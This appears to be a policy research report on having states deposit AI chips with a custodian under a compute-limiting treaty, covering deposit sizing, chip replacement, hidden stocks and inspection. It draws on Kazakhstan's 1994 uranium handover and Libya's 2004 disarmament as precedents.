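The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in any cluster outside a monitored facility. This limit follows from the same arithmetic as the limit of 4,000. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a threshold 100 times lower than 10^26, and it assumes chips do 2.5 times as much work. Together, these differences make the limit 250 times smaller, which reduces 4,000 chips to 16.

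The treaty commentary on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book from MIRI, adds practical reasons for a limit of 16 chips. Sixteen chips could reach 10^22 operations, the level at which a run would need approval, in 7.3 days. Their owner could easily break that rule, but would need two years to break the upper one. Hardly any hobbyist owns that many chips. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The commentary says it is unclear whether clusters of 1,000 chips can be found easily, and that clusters of fewer than 100 would probably be hard to find. It says even a limit of 16 will be difficult to enforce, though an international body could later reduce it to 8.

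The limit of sixteen applies to each cluster, however, and a country could have many clusters. Linking 250 of them would combine 4,000 chips. The treaty is meant to prevent this through a ban on AI research and some monitoring of chip sales. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report a similar concern that regulators of rented computing might have to set their thresholds ten times lower if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters. For a deposit, the founding members should therefore limit the entrant's total across all its sites. They could probably leave out home computers, since Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train very powerful models on large numbers of them.

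### How quickly a deposit can be replaced

A deposit of 60,000 H100s is small compared with what the industry now makes. The world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By then the H100, which dates from 2022, accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 accounted for most of it.

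Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will make about 6 million chips in 2026. They put a B300 at about 3.5 times the speed of an H100, so 17,000 B300s would replace the whole deposit. That is roughly one day of Nvidia's production.

China is one of the few entrants that could make its own replacements. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, and its best chip that year is about half as fast as an H100. At that speed, Huawei's output would be 750,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 62,500 a month. This is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output, but enough to replace the deposit in less than a month. China also has other suppliers. The market research firm IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 572,000 from Huawei and 678,000 from Nvidia, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter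 Shift* (2026).

Estimates of China's existing stock vary widely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a stock of around 2 million. In October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put China's stock at 231,000, presumably because they counted only chips in known clusters. The imagined entrant would have a twentieth of China's capacity on the higher estimate and nearly half on the lower one.

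An entrant could also fill the gap by buying or renting chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that American rules introduced in January 2026 would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, though deliveries had not begun by September. H200s are as fast as H100s and have more memory. Chinese companies already rent the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign clouds, and this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which drew on a report in the *South China Morning Post*. If the founding members want to limit what an entrant can train, they have to count the chips it rents as well as the ones it owns.

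### Keeping the deposit up to date

Suppose the entrant buys or makes 5,000 H100-equivalents a month. If it deposits 60,000 chips at the start and never adds to them, it will have 100,000 outside custody after a year, as many as it had before the deposit.

Even the much larger deposit of 96,000 chips soon becomes less effective. The entrant begins its forbidden run on the 4,000 chips it has kept and adds each new batch as it arrives. After *t* months, it has completed about 4,000*t* + 2,500*t*² chip-months of work. The run takes 95,000 chip-months, so the entrant finishes it in about five and a half months instead of two years.

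To prevent this, the founding members could set the deposit by what remains outside it:

*D* = *N* − *W*/(*sT*)

Here *D* is the required deposit and *N* is the entrant's total stock. *W* is the number of operations in the run that the founding members want to prevent, *s* is the number of useful operations a chip performs in a day, and *T* is the shortest time, in days, that they are willing to let the run take. The entrant may keep *W*/(*sT*) chips, which is about 4,000 if *W* is 10^26 operations and *T* is two years.

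Each month's top-up then consists of all the new chips plus any reduction in the number the entrant may keep. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the limit drops from 4,000 to about 3,450 after the first month, so the entrant would hand over 5,000 new chips and about 550 old ones. After a year it would own 160,000 chips and keep fewer than 700. New chips account for most of the top-up, so tracking deliveries accurately matters more than settling the dispute about algorithmic progress.

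A softer rule would keep the deposit at 60 percent of the total, which means adding 3,000 of each month's 5,000 new chips. This maintains the threat of forfeiture, because the entrant always has more than half its stock at risk. But the number of chips at home would still grow, reaching 64,000 after a year, which is enough to finish the run in 45 days.

The stricter rule is hard on a sincere entrant, whose banks and hospitals would soon rely almost entirely on chips held by someone else. It is probably tolerable only if those institutions can keep using the chips remotely. The rule would also be easier to apply to an importer than to a chip producer. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three make the fast memory they need. The founding members could have an importer's new chips shipped straight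 to the custodian, but they would have no such control over a state with its own factories.

### Destroying, sealing, depositing or lending

What happens to the chips also affects how much an entrant gives up and how much it proves. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, 60,000 H100s are worth about $1.9 billion. In a year, they could complete seven and a half runs of 10^26 operations each.

| What happens to the 60,000 chips | Loss to a sincere entrant | What the founding members can be sure of | What they can still withhold |
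|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The chips, for good | Nobody will use these chips again | Nothing |
| Storage, switched off | All computing during storage | Nobody is using them now | The chips, which are ageing |
| Deposit with remote use | Some privacy and convenience | Where they are, and what they run if someone monitors it | The chips and access to them |
| Loan to the joint project | The computing, in return for any share in the results | The project is using them | The chips, when the loan ends |

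Destroying the chips is the easiest option to verify, because inspectors only have to watch it once, at a site they trust. It also avoids any argument about who will guard the chips. But afterwards the founding members have nothing to return as a reward or keep as a penalty. An entrant that obtains 5,000 new chips a month would replace the destroyed chips in a year, and their loss would then no longer restrain it.

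The MIRI commentary regards collecting chips in monitored sites as the only workable alternative to destroying the world's stock, because the security features in current chips are too weak for remote control. It also notes that collected chips are easier to destroy later if a party keeps breaking the treaty.

A sincere entrant gives up much more if its chips are switched off than if it can use them remotely. But the founding members then don't have to distinguish ordinary workloads from forbidden ones, since any power use would be a violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that future chips could record for themselves when they are on. Sealed storage makes most sense as a temporary measure, for the months before a custodian can reliably monitor what the chips run.

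A loan wastes the least computing, since the joint project could use the 60,000 chips to do a run of 10^26 operations in about 48 days. Lending is also the riskiest choice for the entrant, because it strengthens a group that might still turn the entrant away. A willingness to lend is therefore good evidence that the entrant trusts the founding members, but weaker evidence that they can trust the entrant. An entrant that planned to cheat might still lend chips in exchange for an early look at the project's methods.

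### Old chips and surplus chips

A state could try to satisfy the founding members with equipment it no longer wants. Counting in H100-equivalents partly solves this, since slower chips count for less. But old chips use more electricity for the same work, so an owner may want to get rid of them even at their reduced count. Tang and Tran note that American data centres were already retiring H200s in early 2026. If the founding members asked for 60,000 H100-equivalents without further conditions, an entrant could buy retired chips, deposit those and keep all its original stock.

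A limit on what the entrant keeps closes this loophole. However much old equipment the entrant hands over, it still has to give up its good chips until only 4,000 H100-equivalents remain. Its remaining capacity will then be low whether or not any particular chip was a real sacrifice, so the founding members no longer have to judge that. They may still want to, because a state that gives up only surplus chips has revealed little about its intentions.

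An entrant could take some advantage of how chips are counted. Epoch AI converts chips by their maximum speed on eight-bit numbers and warns that the results are approximate, since chips also differ in memory and software. The conversion works best for training. An entrant could therefore keep the chips with the most memory, which are better at running finished models than their converted count suggests. One remedy would be to let the custodian choose which chips to take, or draw them at random from the entrant's register.

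### Chips that nobody declared

Every figure so far assumes that the founding members know the size of the entrant's stock. If their estimate of 100,000 is 5 percent too low, the entrant has another 5,000 chips, more than the 4,000 it is supposed to keep.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building, so satellites will usually reveal it. The cooling for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. They conclude that if a state is actively hiding its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out.

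These limits reduce the value of the last part of a deposit. Suppose the founding members can't rule out a hidden stock of 10,000 chips. An entrant with that stock and 4,000 declared chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 207 days. Handing over the 4,000 would only extend this to 289 days. At that point the founding members would do better to look for hidden chips than to demand more declared ones.

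Hidden chips also weaken the deposit as a signal, because a cheating state with 40,000 chips hidden in a mine can hand over its declared stock almost as readily as a sincere state can. An unusually generous offer could even be a reason to search more closely for hidden chips.

Sales records offer some help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census based on manufacturers' records would find the great majority of existing chips, though it could hardly prove that no government had a secret data centre. If an entrant has always imported its chips legally, the founding members could compare its declaration with suppliers' sales. For China, the uncertainty about smuggling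 alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, thirteen times the imagined entrant's stock.

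## Kazakhstan's uranium, 1994: how a handover was carried out

States have sent nuclear material abroad before, and one such handover is documented in detail. In November 1994, in an operation the Americans called Project Sapphire, Kazakhstan let the United States fly about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from a factory in the east of the country to a storage site in Tennessee. HEU is uranium that contains at least 20 percent U-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. This batch was about 90 percent U-235, the level weapons usually need, and was enough for at least twenty bombs.

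### The offer

The uranium lay in a storeroom at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. Ulba had made fuel for a secret class of Soviet submarines, and when the project ended nobody collected what was left. Staff recorded the quantities by hand in books, according to *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, a profile by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. After the Soviet Union broke up, the plant lost most of its orders and its workers went unpaid for months.

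Accounts differ on how the Americans learned of the uranium. Andy Weber, then a diplomat at the US embassy, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium* that his car mechanic asked whether he wanted to buy some. Months of dinners and a hunting trip with the plant's director, Vitaly Mette, followed. In December 1993, a go-between handed Weber a slip of paper that gave the amount as 600 kilograms and the enrichment as 90 percent. Janet Bogue, another diplomat at the embassy, recalled in an oral history edited by Allegar that Kazakhstan's science minister mentioned the uranium to an American colleague while they were skiing.

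These stories matter because a factory director trying to sell abandoned stock reveals little about a government's intentions. Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, holds that the country's leaders decided first and deliberately chose an informal channel, but Weber remembers working to turn what felt like a black-market deal into a secret agreement between governments. The offer was certainly government policy by February 1994, when President Nursultan Nazarbayev agreed to let an American expert inspect the material.

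### Eight cans out of a thousand

Weber and the expert, Elwood Gift of the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, went to Ulba in early March. They found the uranium in steel buckets, protected by an antique padlock and one armed guard. They pointed to buckets at random, and the staff opened them.

Gift (1994), in *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, compared samples from eight cans with the plant's list, which gave the enrichment of every can. The samples averaged 89.62 percent U-235 and matched the list to within 0.7 of a percentage point. Most of the material was a mixture of uranium and beryllium, so Gift also measured how much of each sample was uranium. The list was less reliable on uranium content, giving 18.3 percent for one powder that measured 26.25 percent.

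The eight samples were good evidence of what the material was, but not of how much there was. If one in twenty of the cans had held only scrap, a random sample of eight would have missed all of them about two-thirds of the time.

From other isotopes in the samples, Gift could also tell that Soviet engineers had used some uranium recovered from plutonium-production reactors, which Kazakhstan had not been asked to prove. American officials expected Russia to be sensitive about this kind of discovery, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*.

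### Washington hesitates and Moscow shrugs

Jeffrey Starr, a Pentagon official, led a team from several agencies. The team first considered leaving the uranium where it was, behind better locks, but rejected this because Kazakhstan couldn't afford the upkeep and its political future was uncertain. Weber recalls that the Department of Energy opposed a purchase, arguing that it would create a market for such material. Weber answered that anyone selling bomb material should come to the United States first.

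Russia had to be told about the transfer because the planes would cross its airspace. A junior official at its atomic energy ministry, Minatom, asked for a cut of the proceeds, according to Tirpak's *Project Sapphire* (1995). Vice President Al Gore then wrote to the Russian prime minister, taking care not to ask for permission. Nazarbayev telephoned President Boris Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere. Russia had little interest in the material. According to Laumulin's *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (1995), Moscow had already declined to buy it, calling it nuclear waste.

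### Packing and flying

President Clinton approved the mission on 7 October 1994, ten months after Weber received the slip of paper. Three C-5 transport planes brought 31 people with their own heaters, generators and a portable processing plant. The fullest account of what followed is the *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a short document by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which later declassified it.

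The team found 1,032 containers of assorted shapes. Technicians dried the contents in ovens, put them into small cans and packed the cans into steel drums with foam inserts. They had to calculate how much beryllium each package could safely hold, because too much could have started a chain reaction. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, and had filled 448 drums by 11 November.

Several things went wrong. Members of the team discussed classified details in the hotel and called home on local phone lines. One plant employee repeatedly gave them false information and led two of them into a building where a container of uranium and beryllium was on fire. Bad weather and mechanical trouble then delayed the planes for days. Kazakh troops escorted the drums to the airport over black ice. They used two convoys because only one plane had arrived in time for the first. The planes flew nonstop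 to Delaware, refuelling in the air, and trucks took the uranium to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge.

Sources differ on whether two or three planes carried everything out, and DTRA's report gives both numbers. In its detailed chronology, one plane left on 20 November with half the uranium and two left the next day. Kassenova gives the same sequence, so three is probably right. The original orders assigned two planes to the uranium and the others to people and equipment, which may be why the National Security Archive (2014) counts two.

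### How much uranium was there?

In 1995, the nonproliferation scholar William Potter wrote in Transitions that the team had removed more HEU than the declared inventory. A year later, the *Washington Times* reported the opposite. As NTI recounts, the newspaper said that workers diluting the uranium had found 54.5 kilograms less than the 581 that Kazakhstan had declared. The published weights are hard to reconcile:

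| Weight | Where the figure comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 kg | DTRA | Everything in the containers, including beryllium and graphite |
| About 600 kg | The slip of paper, DTRA and most later accounts | HEU, although DTRA calls it U-235 |
| 581 kg | Kazakhstan's declaration, in NTI | HEU before precise measurement |
| 558 kg | Laumulin | U-235 |
| About 527 kg | The 1996 newspaper report, in NTI | HEU found during dilution |
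| 194 kg | Minatom, in NTI | Uranium-beryllium tablets and uranium oxide that Russia thought were there |

The declared weight was 581 kilograms, which was probably rounded up to 600. Laumulin's figure gives Potter's claim some support, since 558 kilograms of U-235 at 90 percent enrichment would mean 620 kilograms of HEU. But the later, lower figure is likely to be more accurate, because workers can measure uranium more precisely as they process it. The shortfall also roughly matches the difference between the weight of the HEU and the weight of the U-235 in it, though the Department of Energy did not offer that explanation. The department said that nothing was missing and that both governments had known the numbers were rough. The aim had been to "secure the material first and perform precise characterization of the material later."

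*Staff Observations of Department of Energy (DOE) and Lockheed Martin Energy Systems' Support of Project Sapphire* (Andrews, 1995), a memo for the federal board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, describes one part of that later work, a plan to run about 850 tests on 130 of the 1,300 cans at Y-12. The plan had still not been carried out in October 1995, when the last cans left for the company that would dilute them. The board's chairman, Conway (1996), advised the Department of Energy to do such sampling before the material reached the United States in any similar operation. HeMade this recommendation for safety reasons, but earlier tests would also have made the dispute over the missing uranium easier to settle.

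### Inspectors for the receiving side

Y-12 stored uranium of the kind used in American weapons, and outsiders had only Washington's word that Kazakhstan's uranium would not be added to that stock. So the United States offered to place the shipment under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the agency uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material. As a country with an acknowledged nuclear arsenal, the United States had no general duty to do this, but it wanted an independent body to see that the processing was open and irreversible. The company Babcock & Wilcox then diluted the uranium for use as power-station fuel, and the proceeds were to go to the US Treasury.

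### What Kazakhstan received and what it gave up

Kazakhstan asked the United States to keep the price secret. Starr told the Manassas Journal Messenger that Kazakhstan received the uranium's market value but wanted more, so the United States added a $20 million aid package. NTI cites estimates of $10 million to $20 million for the total, Kazakhstan's ambassador gave a figure of $20 million to $30 million, and Laumulin thought it was under $20 million. Time's *Arms Control* quoted a Pentagon source who put it at about $100 million, which may include other assistance.

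Much of the aid came as goods, including 102 computers, 80 printers, 20 Nikon cameras and eight pursuit vehicles. Starr says that serious talks on the aid package began only once the uranium was in America, which he took as a sign of Kazakhstan's trust. In autumn 1995, Laumulin complained that compensation of roughly $20 million had still not arrived.

The uranium was of little use to Kazakhstan, which did not want a bomb. The Ulba plant had no equipment for turning such uranium into reactor fuel until a project that began in 2001. If Kazakhstan kept the uranium, it would have to guard it, and the Americans found crates at the plant addressed to Tehran. Kazakhstan had also voted in December 1993 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, which required it to open its nuclear plants to inspectors.

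The same uranium would have been very valuable to a government that wanted a bomb. Kassenova points out that Kazakhstan never had the codes for the Soviet missiles on its soil but fully controlled the nuclear material, which would have given a weapons programme a good start. A dishonest government could also have sold the uranium, which Tirpak thought might have fetched billions of dollars on the black market.

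### A sale or a signal?

Project Sapphire looks like a good signal even though Kazakhstan sacrificed very little, because an insincere government would have lost much more. A government that secretly wanted nuclear weapons would have given up an ingredient it couldn't make, while one that had abandoned them got rid of a security problem and received some money.

But Kazakhstan does not seem to have acted mainly to remove suspicion. In May 1992, Nazarbayev had already promised in writing to eliminate the nuclear weapons on its territory within seven years. Libya was under much heavier suspicion when it shipped out its centrifuges in 2004. The Kazakh and American governments also kept Sapphire secret until the uranium had reached Tennessee, which they probably would not have done if their main aim had been to reassure other countries. Defense Secretary William Perry presented it as a success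 in stopping the spread of weapons when he announced it in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994).

The shipment did not remove all the material Kazakhstan could have used to make a bomb. The country still had 2,900 kilograms of unused reactor fuel enriched to 26 percent, and spent fuel containing about three tonnes of plutonium. A government that secretly wanted a bomb could have given up the Ulba uranium and kept this fuel, although either kind would have needed further processing before use in a weapon. Similarly, an entrant to a chip custody scheme could hand over its declared chips and keep undeclared ones.

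Events around the transfer support the view that it confirmed a wider choice to disarm. The last warheads left for Russia by the end of April 1995, and American specialists later helped to destroy the tunnels at the Soviet test site. Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that Kazakhstan relies on Russia to enrich its uranium and has no access to enrichment technology. It attributes the country's nuclear policy to economic and strategic calculation as well as to a national identity that values disarmament. Laumulin likewise thought the government wanted both to prove its commitment to nonproliferation and to raise its standing in Washington. Other countries evidently came to trust Kazakhstan. The IAEA later put a reserve of low-enriched reactor fuel at Ulba, and RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reported in 2026 that Kazakhstan had offered to store Iran's enriched uranium there.

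Fear of theft explains why the uranium left in 1994, and payment made it easier for Kazakhstan to agree. Neither explains why Kazakhstan accepted such a modest sum or shipped the uranium before agreeing on the aid. A wish for good relations with the United States explains that better, and it would have made little sense for a government planning to build a bomb. The shipment added to a record that was already fairly convincing, and would have proved much less on its own. The same would be true of a chip deposit from an entrant that kept its research laboratories open and refused inspections.

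### The same steps with chips

If the imagined entrant were about to hand over 60,000 of its 100,000 chips, its equivalent of Ulba's list of cans would be a register of each chip's serial number, server and site. The register would be easier to check than a weight, because two governments can argue over whether a drum holds 1.2 or 1.3 kilograms of uranium, but not over whether a chip is listed.

Anyone can copy a printed serial number, though, so the founding members would need to check that the chips are genuine. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips contain a cryptographic key from the factory, which is much harder to copy than a label. The founding members could compare the keys and serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. At Ulba, the original owner's records were nearly useless, since Minatom expected only a third of what was there.

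Inspectors also have to check that the chips work, because an entrant could keep its good chips and deliver failed ones. Each server could run a calculation with a known answer while inspectors timed it. A slow result might mean that a cheaper chip had been given a false label, and a wrong answer might mean that a chip was damaged. The test would take hours and, unlike the analysis of Gift's samples, wouldn't need a laboratory, so inspectors could run it on every server before anyone unplugged it. They might open a smaller number of servers to look for altered parts. If 1 percent of the chips had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors should choose the sample themselves on the day, as Weber and Gift did. The entrant should be allowed to remove its storage drives first, so that the inspectors don't learn more than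 they need to.

Transport would be a bigger job than in 1994. A server with eight H100s weighs around 130 kilograms, so the servers for 60,000 chips would weigh close to 1,000 tonnes. The risk of theft would be greatest once the servers were packed. Tirpak noted that the drums made the uranium safe for anyone to handle, including a thief, and a crated server is easier to steal than one bolted into a rack. Each side could put its own numbered seal on every crate and send its own guards with the shipment, so that neither could open a crate unnoticed.

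The founding members should repeat the tests as soon as the chips arrive, to avoid Sapphire's weakest step. If a chip passed before departure and fails afterwards with its seals intact, the journey probably damaged it. If a seal is broken or the key has changed, someone may have swapped the chip. Both sides should agree in advance on how many failures are acceptable and who replaces the failed chips. Otherwise, a few hundred failures could lead to an accusation of cheating, as 54.5 kilograms of uranium did in Sapphire.

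The entrant also needs protection after delivery, because the custodian may be a state with its own AI programme. If the chips are supposed to stay switched off, outside inspectors could check the seals and read the electricity meters. This would reassure the entrant, much as the IAEA reassured anyone concerned about what Y-12 would do with Kazakhstan's uranium. The founding members would also benefit, because the inspectors would find out if any chips had been secretly returned to the entrant.

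### Where the comparison fails

Babcock & Wilcox diluted the uranium with material containing much less U-235. Reversing this takes an enrichment plant, which Kazakhstan didn't have, so once the dilution was finished the two governments had nothing left to quarrel over. They had never planned to return the uranium or set conditions for forfeiting it. A stored chip, however, will work for whoever plugs it in. This makes escrow possible, because the custodian has something worth giving back, but someone also has to guard the chips for as long as they are useful.

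That may not be very long. Laumulin reports that the uranium had been at Ulba since at least 1976, and it was still fit for weapons in 1994. Chips become outdated within a few years and are far easier to replace. The imagined entrant could replace the chips it deposited in a year, while Kazakhstan could not have produced another 600 kilograms of HEU or bought it on any legal market.

The sacrifices also differ, because Kazakhstan gave up material that had sat unused for years, whereas the entrant's chips may be serving its banks and hospitals. Sapphire shows that two governments with little shared history can move dangerous material safely when its owner wants to be rid of it. It is much weaker evidence that a state would part with equipment it still uses, and Perry said the conditions for the operation may have been unique.

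## Libya's centrifuges, 2004: what the giver received and what followed

Libya's surrender is a harder test than Kazakhstan's. The uranium in Project Sapphire was left over from a Soviet project, while Libya was still building its nuclear weapons programme and had hidden it from the IAEA for more than twenty years. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had long supported terrorism, and few Western governments trusted him. In 2004 he let the United States remove almost the whole programme, and in return it lifted most of its sanctions. Seven years later American, British and French forces bombed his army, and rebels overthrew him.

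### The most sensitive items went first

Libya approached the British and American intelligence services in March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, but it did not yet admit to a nuclear weapons programme. In October, Western governments diverted a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to increase its share of U-235. Libya then showed American and British experts some of its secret sites, and on 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

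DeSutter (2004), the State Department official who coordinated the removal, described it to the Senate in *Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*. On 8 January 2004 the three governments agreed on a checklist of priority items. Libya handed over its nuclear weapon designs on 20 January, and they left on a chartered plane two days later. In the early hours of 26 January, an American C-17 took off with 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of documents and equipment. It carried centrifuges, the uranium gas they enrich, and the guidance sets from Libya's five best missiles. Tobey (2014) recounts in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* that the Americans had painted over the plane's markings at Libya's request.

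This was under 5 percent of the total weight (Abraham, 2004, *Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham*). The rest went by sea in March. Tobey puts it at 1,000 tons, or 55 lorry loads, and the Americans had eight days to load the ship. After three days the Libyans had delivered only ten loads. The American team leader complained to Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, and that night Libya closed the roads between the depots and the docks to civilian traffic. The remaining loads arrived on time. Arab News (2004) reported a White House figure of only 500 tons for the ship's cargo, but DeSutter later confirmed the higher figure.

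DeSutter told The Washington Times (2008) that the team wanted the sensitive material out "before anybody could change their mind". For example, the missiles' guidance sets fitted on the first plane, and the missiles could not be used without them, so it mattered less that the missiles themselves stayed until March.

Removing the weapon designs gave the least assurance, because nobody could be sure that flying the paper to Washington had removed the last copy. Libya told the IAEA in 2004 that it had received the designs only on paper. The agency later concluded that Khan's network had also sent them electronically, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011).

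The servers for 60,000 AI chips would weigh about as much as Libya's sea shipment, so the founding members would face a similar choice of what to take first. They would probably want the newest chips and the fast network switches that combine thousands of chips into one cluster. Removing the switches would make the remaining chips much less useful for a large training run until they were shipped. The effect would be temporary, because an entrant could replace switches more easily than Libya could replace missile guidance sets.

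### Who controlled the items

The Americans and the IAEA argued for weeks about who was in charge. The agency insisted it had the mandate on nuclear matters. The Bush administration thought American and British experts should lead because their governments' talks had produced Gaddafi's decision. They also disagreed about the programme itself, which the IAEA considered far from producing a weapon and Washington considered more advanced.

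Under an agreement reached in Vienna on 19 January, a week before the C-17 left, the IAEA would handle verification and the United States and Britain would move the items. Some differences remained. The Southeast Missourian's *Agreement reached on dismantling nuke program* (2004) quoted a diplomat as saying, "The Americans are not interested in having their hands tied."

The IAEA also needed the equipment as evidence, to check Libya's account and trace the suppliers. It therefore sealed some of the items before they left Libya and told member states in a note that they would stay under its "seal and oversight" (IAEA, 2004). DeSutter, however, told the Senate that the weapon designs were "in U.S. custody". Both descriptions were accurate, because the agency had a legal hold on items kept in a building the United States controlled.

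| Item | Who had it afterwards | What the IAEA kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon designs | United States | A seal, and an invitation to watch the Americans break it |
| Centrifuges and parts | United States | Seals on some items and access to all of them |
| Fresh reactor fuel containing about 16 kg of HEU | Russia | Seals before the flight and supervision of the loading |
| 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate | Libya | Inspections on site |

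Libya had no further say over anything that left the country, and nobody planned to return any of it. The IAEA's position was better but still weak, because its seals could show that someone had opened a container but not stop them, and being invited gave it no power to veto anything. This hardly mattered for documents, but it could matter a great deal for chips, since a custodian that secretly switched on all 60,000 could finish a large training run in seven weeks. Inspectors who came every three months might not find the broken seal until after the model was finished.

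The IAEA sent two officials from countries that already had nuclear weapons to examine the designs, presumably so that nobody would learn how to make a bomb. The founding members and the entrant could likewise choose chip inspectors who have little to gain from seeing either side's software. Before the entrant announces anything, they should also agree on who may hold, open and examine the chips. In Libya's case, the argument over such questions started after the announcement and lasted a month, during which Gaddafi could have reconsidered.

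Equipment can also incriminate the state that gives it up. The Americans let the IAEA analyse the whole inventory in Tennessee, partly to check whether Libya had declared everything. In March 2004 the agency's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. But it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only", so no punishment followed. A state handing over AI chips might need similar leniency. If some of the chips were smuggled, their serial numbers would help investigators identify the dealers, so without a promise of amnesty the state would have a reason to keep those chips hidden.

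### What Libya got in return

The American concessions came in three steps, which DeSutter set out in September 2004 in *Completion of Verification Work in Libya* (2004):

| Phase | What Libya did | What the United States then did |
|---|---|---|
| I, January 2004 | Gave up the most sensitive items | Lifted travel restrictions and let American firms with old holdings in Libya negotiate their return |
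| II, from February | Shipped out the rest and destroyed over 3,000 unfilled chemical munitions | Allowed trade and investment, and upgraded its diplomatic office in Tripoli |
| III, until September | Gave inspectors access to sites, staff and documents | Ended most remaining economic sanctions and released over $1 billion in frozen assets |

Libya did benefit from the handover. DeSutter said that Tripoli's empty hotels had filled with Western businessmen, and in 2008 Condoleezza Rice became the first American secretary of state to visit Libya since 1953. But Libya always had to move first. DeSutter said that Washington and London "did not offer specific promises or rewards", and that the only deal was that both sides would act in good faith. In September 2004 Libya was still on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism.

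Libya had bargained much harder over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), it offered each victim's family $4 million when the United Nations lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States did, and $2 million when Washington took Libya off its terrorism list. It also set a deadline, after which the families would get only $1 million more. Paying in instalments let Libya withhold money if Washington was slow, whereas the centrifuges gave it no such leverage once they were in Tennessee.

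By 2009 Gaddafi was complaining publicly that the world had not rewarded him. That November, Libya was due to send Russia its last highly enriched uranium, 5.2 kilograms in spent reactor fuel. Libyan officials suddenly halted the shipment, and the Russian plane left empty, according to a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Tripoli, *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* (2009). American experts had seen only one armed guard at the site and warned that the containers could crack within three months. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the ambassador that Libya was "fed up" with the slow pace of relations and asked for military equipment and other compensation, according to The Moscow Times' *Memos Reveal U.S.-Libya Standoff Over Uranium* (2010). Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called Kusa, by then foreign minister, to affirm the American commitment to better relations, and the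 uranium left on 21 December.

The amount was less than a fifth of what a bomb would need, by the estimate used for Kazakhstan's uranium. It was valuable to Libya because Libya had almost nothing else left to withhold. If an entrant's rewards are as vague as Libya's were, the founding members should expect trouble over the last batch of chips, even if the earlier batches arrived smoothly.

### How much Libya gave up

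Libya had bought a lot of equipment but could do little with it. The IAEA's May 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, lists twenty complete centrifuges of an older type and most of the parts for 200 more, but not their rotors, the parts that spin. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a newer type. It had received two for testing and a large number of parts, again without rotors. Inspectors found the parts still in their boxes.

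Libya's largest fully assembled group of centrifuges had nine machines, and Libya had never put uranium through them, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. The country had nearly two tonnes of uranium gas, enough for one weapon after enrichment, and no plant to make more. It also had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon designs.

American intelligence had thought Libya was closer to a bomb than it was. In 1999 analysts judged that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015, and in 2001 they moved the date up to 2007. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a presidential commission's review of American intelligence, found the 2007 date unrealistic. The analysts had known what Libya was buying and assumed it could make the parts work. Gaddafi said in July 2009 that Libya had been close to a bomb, but he was complaining about his reward at the time and had reason to exaggerate what he had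 given up.

Libya therefore mainly gave up the chance of a bomb much later. Even that chance was worth less after October 2003, when the seizure of the ship showed that Western intelligence was watching Libya's suppliers. The commission thought lack of progress may have been one reason for Gaddafi's decision. This weakens the surrender as a costly signal, because a leader who still wanted a bomb had less to lose than if the programme had been working.

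The same could happen with chips. An entrant might offer its stock because its engineers can't get good models out of it, or because export controls have cut off spare parts. The offer would then show the founding members a lack of ability as well as a lack of ambition. The ambition might return if the project's methods later gave the entrant that ability.

### Why Washington believed it

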